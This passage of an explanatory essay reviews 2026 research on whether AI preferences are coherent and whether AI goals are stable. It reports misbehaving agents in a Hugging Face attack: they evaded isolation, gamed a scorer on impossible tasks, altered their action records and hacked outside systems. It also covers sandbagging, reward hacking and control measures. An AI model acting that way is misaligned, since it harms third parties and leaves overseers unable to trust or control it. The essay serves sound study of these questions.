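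Researchers tested seven publicly downloadable models on four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the violations of transitivity were larger than a single ranking with equal noise for every item would produce. The choices remained significantly intransitive when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

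The equal-noise condition matters because the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues lets the variance differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The formula gives 84 per cent for A over B, 60 per cent for B over C, and 69 per cent for A over C. That violates strong stochastic transitivity, since 69 is less than 84, even though the means give a single ordering. A reliable cycle, like the one with the athlete, would be better evidence against the Thurstonian model, because in that model the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

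Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, and tested it by repeatedly hiding a fifth of the pairs and predicting them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the runaway car and the half-lives. On the car dilemmas, Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering, which favoured sparing children and pregnant women. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into three orderings. One was similar to Gemma's and had 59 per cent of the weight, another favoured law-abiding and high-status people and had 26 per cent, and the third had the rest. DeepSeek-R1 14B apparently needed almost five orderings, but that estimate is doubtful because the method worked well on artificial data only with up to four.

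Separate orderings also don't always reflect separate sets of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering put Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while two of its other orderings put it third. Population is a matter of fact, so this disagreement comes from factual error.

The moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected are less favourable to the idea of a mixture. Any ordering that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So if a model draws its orderings at random,

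P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

If the first two choices each happen 90 per cent of the time, for example, the third must happen at least 80 per cent of the time. Only 13 of the 60 sets (22 per cent) were consistent with any mixture of orderings. In 36 sets (60 per cent), every choice followed a single ordering at least half the time. Only 8 sets (13 per cent) followed one at least 90 per cent of the time in every choice.

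These tests can disagree because they demand different things, as four imaginary models show:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Fits one ordering at least half the time | Strong stochastic transitivity | Fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.69 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | No | No | Yes |

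The 60 per cent figure is impressive because, if coin tosses decided all 21 choices in a set, only about one set in 416 would fit an ordering of seven principles. The Thurstonian model is also a kind of mixture of orderings, since each random draw of utilities puts the outcomes in some order. The 47 sets that fail the mixture test therefore can't fit that model exactly either. Chawla and colleagues have good evidence that several orderings often predict choices better than one does, but this doesn't show that any number of orderings would reproduce a model's choices exactly.

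### Costs, odds and prices

Most choices that matter involve uncertainty, so coherent preferences should also show up in how a model weighs risks. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. They separately asked how likely the illness was, then used both sets of answers to work out how heavily the model seemed to weigh each kind of mistake.

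For example, suppose the penalty is 10 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of illness is 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing it and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for ruling it out, so deferring is best. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, so diagnosing is best. A model with stable penalties should switch between decisions at the same probabilities in every case.

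Yamin and colleagues found that the models, which included GPT-5 at two settings, made the decision implied by their inferred costs in 61 to 82 per cent of cases. For the costs that the models themselves reported, the range was only 24 to 60 per cent. The comparison favours the inferred costs because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions, but the gap is still large enough to make self-reports a poor guide. Even the higher figures may overstate how consistent some models' preferences are, because those models deferred almost every decision in some settings, which made their decisions easy to predict.

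Adding a probability to the prompt raised the agreement to between 85 and 100 per cent, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. It also changed how much weight the model's decisions implicitly gave to different errors. Being given its own estimate might help a decision-maker with a fixed utility function to calculate, but it shouldn't change how bad it considers a missed illness.

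Emotional prompts can change a model's preferences much more. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often. One of these, the small model Qwen3-4B, chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by their average payoffs. It would turn down a guaranteed $5 for a 10 per cent chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. But when the prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, and when told to feel anger, it took some gambles that paid less on average than the sure sum.

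Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under these prompts. A model's choices can therefore be fairly coherent within each conversation but fit different utility functions in different conversations. A defender of coherent AI preferences could reply that a model playing a frightened person is following instructions, and that its own preferences haven't changed. That would explain why its choices changed, but it also means researchers can't assume the utilities they measure under one prompt will describe the model under another.

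Prices can also test consistency, because they show how much more a model values one thing than another. A woman who would pay $40 for a lamp and $70 for a chair should be willing to pay up to $30 to swap the lamp for the chair. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numbers like these and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about their own. The inconsistency would still matter for an AI assistant that makes purchases based on such estimates.

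### Seven steps up a ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test of Mazeika and colleagues' claims. They reasoned that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. A hypothetical ladder about press freedom could run from a country that jails all its critics to one that gives every journalist strong legal protection. After checking the ladders for ambiguous steps, they kept 100 of 146.

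The researchers compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, with the order reversed in half of the trials. For each ladder and statement, this gives seven win rates, one per step. The win rates pass the test, which they call strict monotonicity, if they never fall as the ladder goes up. A series of 10, 25, 40, 60, 65, 80 and 90 per cent passes. If the fifth number were 55, the whole series would fail. The results for some of the models were:

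| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |

GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version, with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 agreed with the intended order 99.4 per cent of the time when it compared two steps of a ladder directly, so confusion about which steps were better doesn't explain its worse performance. The failures appeared when it compared the steps with something else. Most models did best on ladders about life and species and worst on those about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text.

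A model can pass this test while ignoring the steps. A model that always picked the first option would pass every time, since all seven win rates would be 50 per cent. A model that always rejected the ladder statement, however good the statement became, would also pass every time. Opus 4.6 has the highest score but also unusually flat win rates, so it may pass partly by ignoring the steps. That probably doesn't explain Mini's lead over GPT-5.4, because Mini's choices followed the steps slightly more often.

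A series can also fail without the model's preferences forming a cycle. If a statement about press freedom beats a rival 95 per cent of the time at step four and 90 per cent at step five, the series fails, but the model still prefers both versions to the rival. Its preferences form a cycle only if the rival usually beats the better version and usually loses to the worse one. The failure rates therefore overstate how often a dealer could exploit these models.

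### How a good ranking can fail a strict test

One ranking can predict 94.4 per cent of a model's choices, even though many models fail the ladder test, in large part because most pairs are easy. Suppose a model ranks 100 outcomes, always follows the ranking when two outcomes are more than five places apart, and otherwise chooses at random. Only 485 of the 4,950 possible pairs are within five places of each other. The ranking will be wrong on about half of those, or 4.9 per cent of all pairs, so it will predict 95.1 per cent of choices correctly even though the model has no stable preference between outcomes within five places of each other.

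The ladder test depends on these small differences, and a series fails if even one step up lowers the win rate. If each of the six steps had the same independent chance of passing, GPT-5.4's pass rate of 58.6 per cent would imply a 91.5 per cent chance per step, and Mini's 74.3 per cent would imply 95.2 per cent. Less strict measures of the same data give much better results. Ajayi and colleagues used a simple formula based on the step number and the rival statement to predict choices they had set aside. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 66 per cent when they shuffled the steps.

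Whether consistency grows with capability therefore depends on the measure. More capable models are more decisive and less sensitive to position, which reduces the Thurstonian loss and the number of cycles. This makes the models easier to predict, but it doesn't guarantee that their choices will reflect small differences in new comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 pass the ladder test about equally often, even with reasoning on for GPT-5.4, although Llama was the least capable of the 20 models Wang and colleagues tested and GPT-5.4 was one of the two most capable.

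The ladder results are limited evidence against a trend, since they include only three sizes of GPT-5.4 and OpenAI may have trained each size differently. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that training a small model to imitate a larger one makes its values more coherent. Reasoning made a bigger difference than size among the GPT-5.4 models, though it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent. If reasoning is the main cause of better consistency, comparing models by benchmark score could miss this, because many of the strongest models also reason more. Newer models have since surpassed all the models in these studies, so the trend may also have changed.

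Inconsistency between nearly equal options is the less serious problem for premise 2, because a wrong choice there makes little difference by the model's own standards, and one utility function still describes its larger preferences well. Rankings that change with the order of the options, or with an instruction to be afraid, are a bigger problem, because the premise requires one utility function to describe an AI's choices across the situations it meets. Developers may remove much of this instability simply because customers want dependable answers. So far, though, the evidence for a single utility function comes mostly from averaging answers over different orders and wordings, and from choices made under a narrow range of prompts.

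## Do AI systems act on stable goals or erratically?

A language model can rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. The risk argument depends on preferences that guide action, so some researchers have tested whether the rankings they infer from a model's choices also predict how well it performs tasks and what it advises. Others have studied how models fail, and what AI agents do when they work on their own for days.

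### Working for a good cause

Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when success would bring about something they rank highly. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition and promised that if the model won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality from terminal illness. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges then picked the better piece without seeing what the prompt had promised.

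The preferred outcome made almost no difference. Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for it won 51.2 per cent of non-tied comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models might have been doing their best already, or the judges might have been unable to tell good work from bad. To check, Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt:

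| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The plea for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could tell when they did. The plea made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. Larger gaps between the two outcomes in a model's ranking didn't help either, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

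Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings don't reveal desires of the kind that motivate animals. That would be good news, because some of the rankings are ugly. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, reports that models ranked elephants above cockroaches, as most people would, but also ranked atheists and Muslims far above Christians. If such rankings affected ordinary work, a model might write a worse grant application for a Christian charity than for a Muslim one.

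The result has other possible explanations. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real. They wrote worse when the sponsor supported something harmful, which is some evidence against this. But developers train models not to help with harm, and harmful words might trigger that habit even if the model expects no money to be paid. Training might also have taught the models to do equally good work for everyone. A conscientious translator works equally well for clients she likes and dislikes, so equal work wouldn't show that the models have no preferences. Either way, the rankings are a poor guide to how good these models' work will be, although Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available.

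### Advice, refusals and test scores

Models' measured preferences affect some of their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and separately ranked 36 of them. The two methods gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

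The researchers then played a user who wanted advice on where to donate. All five models' recommendations closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they liked less. Three of the models explained that giving is a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals involving their favourite recipients, but in only 51 to 61 per cent of those involving their least favourite.

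The advice result is less striking than the correlations suggest, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. The models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence, since nobody had asked the models to be less helpful about some recipients than others.

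Slama and colleagues next asked the models to help a user in a quiz whose winnings would go to a named recipient. Two models answered slightly more accurately when they preferred the recipient, one tended to do slightly worse, and two showed no reliable difference. On longer tasks with tools, the recipient had no significant effect on any model. The researchers wanted to know whether models might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A model can't sandbag for its own ends unless its preferences affect its performance, and they found little sign of that. However, they kept reasoning to a minimum, so a model had little opportunity to work out that a poor answer would serve its preferences.

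In both studies, preferences mattered most when the model was giving its opinion about what is good, and much less when they could only affect the quality of other work. Economic games fall in between, because players choose between outcomes and bear the consequences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to questions outside such games to predict what they would do in the final round, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves. Errors about a partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

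### The survey behind the hot mess theory

If the preferences researchers measure don't drive much of what models do, models might be pursuing some other goal, or no steady goal. Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory predicts that more intelligent systems will tend towards the latter. He supported it in 2023 with a small survey of researchers he knew in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 entities: AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function would explain what each entity does. No one did both rankings, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence.

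Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence, and those who ranked coherence disagreed widely, perhaps because they understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that clever behaviour can look incoherent to someone who doesn't understand it. For example, a crow's goals are much harder to work out than a sea anemone's, though the crow may be just as single-minded.

### Splitting error into two parts

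Hägele and colleagues replaced opinion with measurement. They had a model attempt the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

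Suppose a coding agent repeatedly writes a program that has to pass a test, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If it passes 80 per cent of the time, its average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 below the target. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total error is 0.20, so the error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. Here are the results for other pass rates:

| Pass rate | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
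|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

An agent whose pass rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent makes half as many errors, and its results vary less, but its error-incoherence rises because its bias shrinks even faster. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. The measure describes the kind of errors that remain, not how erratic the agent is overall. Hägele and colleagues state that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence.

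### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all now well behind the best models. The models answered difficult science questions, as well as questions about general knowledge and AI safety, and fixed software bugs. The researchers sorted the tasks by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took. For every model and kind of task, variation accounted for a larger share of the errors on longer tasks. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

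On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. Larger models ended up closer to the minimum, but a larger share of their remaining error came from variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps, since small errors tend to build up unless something corrects them. But these models learned from flawless demonstrations of the right objective, which developers of real systems seldom have, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary training would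 teach the right one.

### Does thinking longer make models erratic?

Models reason longer and guess more when questions are hard, so difficulty alone could explain the link between long reasoning and error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, so they also split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts still had higher error-incoherence, even though accuracy was about the same in both halves.

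This rules out differences between questions as an explanation, but some attempts at the same question can be harder than others. A model that starts badly may spend a long time trying to recover and end up with almost any answer. On the science questions, the worked examples in the prompt also changed between attempts, which may have made some attempts harder.

Changing the amount of reasoning is more informative. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So although long reasoning is a sign that a model's errors are likely to be inconsistent, there is little evidence that it causes the inconsistency.

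Hägele and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to take on longer and harder tasks, on which today's models fail inconsistently. But a task that is hard for today's models may be easy for a later one, and on easy questions in the study, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models'. Future failures may look erratic or consistent depending on whether people give AI harder work faster than it improves.

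### Varied errors with a steady aim

A steady goal can produce varied errors. Suppose three people take a test with four options per question. Alice always picks the same wrong answer because she misremembers a fact. Bob is a saboteur who knows the right answers and picks one of the three wrong ones at random. Carol knows nothing and guesses among all four.

The Brier score, one of the measures of error in the study, takes the difference between an answer and the right answer on each option, squares it and adds up the results. It gives:

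| | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, mistaken | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, saboteur | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Carol, guessing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Bob is the only one with a bad goal, yet he ranks in the middle on the measure. Alice's errors are perfectly consistent, but she isn't pursuing anything sinister. We therefore can't use the measure to determine whether a system has a stable goal. Hägele and colleagues accept part of this point. They say their method's need for a known right answer limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

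An erratic system can also do a lot of damage. Sohl-Dickstein noted in 2023 that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A less coherent system can therefore be more effective if it has enough ability. For example, a system with an ability of 100 that applies 30 per cent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 30, compared with 8 for a system with an ability of 10 that applies 80 per cent.

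An erratic system is also more likely to cause harm the more times it runs. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing some irreversible harm each time it runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 500 independent runs is over 99 per cent.

Combining several unreliable systems can also make them more reliable. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, without changing the bias. If the squared bias were 0.04 and the variance 0.16, averaging sixteen answers would cut the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2. The researchers note that this is impractical when an agent's actions can't be undone. But people in organisations often compare plans before anyone acts, and AI agents that can communicate could do the same.

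Hägele and colleagues say that coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals remains a problem if developers trained the AI to pursue them, and they don't claim that inconsistency makes AI safe. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, this will become the main source of error as models improve and other sources shrink. They therefore consider it relatively more important to study reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

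### One aim, hundreds of agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks much more like reward hacking than random failure. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. According to the benchmark's creators, about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

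METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier recorded every motive it could find:

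| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials of general use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible and tried to get the scorer to pass them anyway.

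The agents were persistent. Within hours they had found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed that a further check would disqualify these answers, and they spent days trying to get around it. The agent that started the main message board had decided that its own task was impossible and asked for ideas. About ten hours later it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. The work slowed only after many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down.

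The agents also coordinated by dividing up the work, keeping one another informed and agreeing on rules for using shared resources. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to a single coordinator. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. One agent considering this reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another called off an experiment after estimating that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of ruining its own attempt. An expected utility maximiser would decide in roughly this way, but the word "utility" is only weak evidence here, because models learn such vocabulary from people.

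The agents were much less impressive at choosing methods. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful. They made confident predictions that soon proved wrong. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The incident therefore supports part of the hot mess picture, but the agents were mostly confused about means, and their aim of getting a pass hardly changed over several days.

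The error-incoherence measure gives a similar result. METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. If joining counts as an error and exactly 90 per cent joined, the squared bias is 0.9² = 0.81 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the error-incoherence is only 0.09 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.1. This figure may overstate how alike the agents were, because they were reading one another's messages and not deciding independently. The 1,200 agents on the board were also a small minority of those OpenAI launched.

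The evidence about motives also calls for caution, because METR had so much material that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it and did not carefully check the classification of motives. Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influences its behaviour. The general pattern is still hard to dismiss, because the agents' messages and actions fit the motives they expressed.

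### The task, the scorer or the model?

The agents' aim could have come from the task OpenAI set, from how they expected to be scored, or from dispositions the models already had. A reader replying to Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, suggests that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task. This suggestion has some merit, since every agent started with an assigned task and most of what they did was an attempt to get credit for it.

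But the instructions allowed only one method and warned that any other would fail. Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside the task, and METR saw no case where an agent concluded that attacking it was part of the assignment. A few had ethical doubts, and one declined to take part. If an agent had cared about the task as OpenAI described it, it would have reported that the task was impossible.

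The automated scorer explains more of the agents' behaviour. If training rewards agents for passing tests, it may teach them to prioritise the verdict over the instructions. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and in the cases METR saw, their aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. This would be the kind of error Hägele and colleagues worry about, where training rewards something other than what developers want. It would also help explain why the agents were so much more motivated than Zhou and Ackerman's models, since training would have rewarded passing tests but may never have rewarded getting a sponsor to fund something the model likes. However, METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation is an inference.

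The scorer doesn't easily explain why agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. They may have cared about agents passing in general, or they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which could account for either. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Several researchers also said these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The models therefore tended to work together before this test, even if the impossible tasks gave them a strong reason to do so.

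The agents' behaviour partly fits Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the 100 agents wanted infrastructure or credentials useful for many purposes, as he would predict. Some agreed to experiments that could end their own runs, which fits less well with his prediction that agents will protect themselves, though he makes an exception for software that can copy itself.

An experiment could help separate the three explanations. Researchers could give the same model an impossible task with a score, the same task without a score, and a task it can solve honestly. If the agents cheated only when there was a score to gain, the scorer would be the likely source of their aim. If they still collected credentials and recruited one another without a score, the aim would seem to come from the model and be more likely to carry over to other work. METR could not run tests like these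 on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and restricted access even for its own researchers.

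## How do the two positions differ on the risk?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very good at breaking into computers and poor at judging whether doing so would help them. People could see that the agents had caused harm without deciding how intelligent the agents were overall. Much of the risk argument similarly doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

Premises 2 to 4 are that an AI's preferences are coherent, concern the world people live in, and conflict with human interests. These premises mean the same thing whether the AI has one ability or many. Premise 5, that the AI could act on its preferences even if people resisted, is harder to defend if intelligence has no single scale. A defender could use such a scale to argue that a more intelligent AI would win a conflict as a stronger chess player wins a game. Without that scale, the defender has to specify which abilities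 would let an AI win and argue that people can build an AI that has them.

Some defenders already accept that intelligence is multidimensional. In a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) counts an agent as having become more intelligent only if it improves on at least one dimension and gets worse on none.

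### Two kinds of intelligence

Häggström was replying to *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), by the philosophers Müller and Cannon. Their objection resembles the charge that Bostrom's book shifts between senses of "intelligence". They take the risk argument to have two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In their view, an AI would need broad, general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is only about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to ends.

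Müller and Cannon don't think using one sense of "intelligence" throughout would help the argument. If intelligence is general, an AI could reflect on its goals and give up bad ones, as people sometimes do. If it is instrumental, superhuman systems such as the Go program AlphaGo already exist, and they are harmless because they can't consider anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous Go program would have to think more like the general. It might notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that could notice these things would never notice that some things matter more than winning at Go.

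Häggström answers that thinking about the off switch helps the program win, while giving up Go does not. Like Omohundro, he expects a machine to judge any change of goal by the goal it already has, and so usually to refuse, but he allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might tell a paperclip maximiser to change its goal, offering 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser agreed and threatening to destroy every paperclip it could find if the maximiser refused. The maximiser would agree because doing so would result in more paperclips.

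Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that a superintelligence might be the best in the world at writing ethics papers and still have no motive to act on them. A commenter in Müller and Cannon's forum discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, makes a similar point with a thought experiment. If you learned that everyone you meet is an unconscious simulation, and that the real human race would be tortured forever unless white won a certain game of Go, you would bribe the opponent without hesitation or much concern for honour. The commenter suggests that a Go-playing AI could see the real world in the same way.

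These replies would fail if every sufficiently intelligent being discovered objective moral truths and acted on them. Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because it requires that such truths exist, that a machine can learn them, and that knowing them is enough to make it act. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41 per cent favoured internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. But Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

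Even if internalism is true, it may not prevent a machine from killing people. Dung reads internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. On that reading, if a machine calls killing wrong and then kills people without hesitation, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which is what critics of premise 2 doubt. An AI with many values that depend on context could use some of them to criticise others, as people do, and might change a great deal in the process. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore more about whether an intelligent system's goals stay fixed than about whether intelligence is one quantity.

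Goals that can change aren't necessarily safe. One commenter in the forum discussion points out that Adolf Hitler and Andrew Wiles, the mathematician who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, were both generally intelligent but spent years pursuing very different goals. Another imagines an AI so busy with Go that it doesn't think about ethics until 30 million years after destroying all life. For reflection to make an AI safe, it would have to happen early enough and lead to good goals. Müller and Cannon themselves conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, though they don't think this would be superintelligence.

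### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) prefer to talk about capability and power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. They argue that people's power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. They regard AI as another tool and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it. They expect control to stay mostly with people and organisations. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, a growing share of people's work will consist of working with AI and controlling it.

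The essay's methods of control include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. For example, a company might let an AI pay invoices totaling up to $5,000 a day, with no way to raise the limit. The AI can't spend more than that, whatever its goals are. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

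This approach has the advantage of not depending on who is right about coherent preferences. The spending limit works equally well against an AI that schemes patiently and one that acts erratically, provided that neither can get around it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did get around the limits OpenAI had set. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this an ordinary security failure that OpenAI can fix. The attack is harder to reconcile with their claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, because it happened during a test and mainly involved an internal model.

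Comparing AI with people who use AI also assumes that the AI cooperates. A hospital with a good AI system may be more capable than the AI alone, but if the doctors approve plans they can't check, much of that capability depends on what the AI is trying to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They contrast forecasting with chess, where enormous amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage. Elections depend partly on luck and on facts nobody has yet. If a candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster who names the likelier winner has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

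Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems had out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so this doesn't refute the prediction, but it suggests that AI can surpass the best human persuaders by more than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

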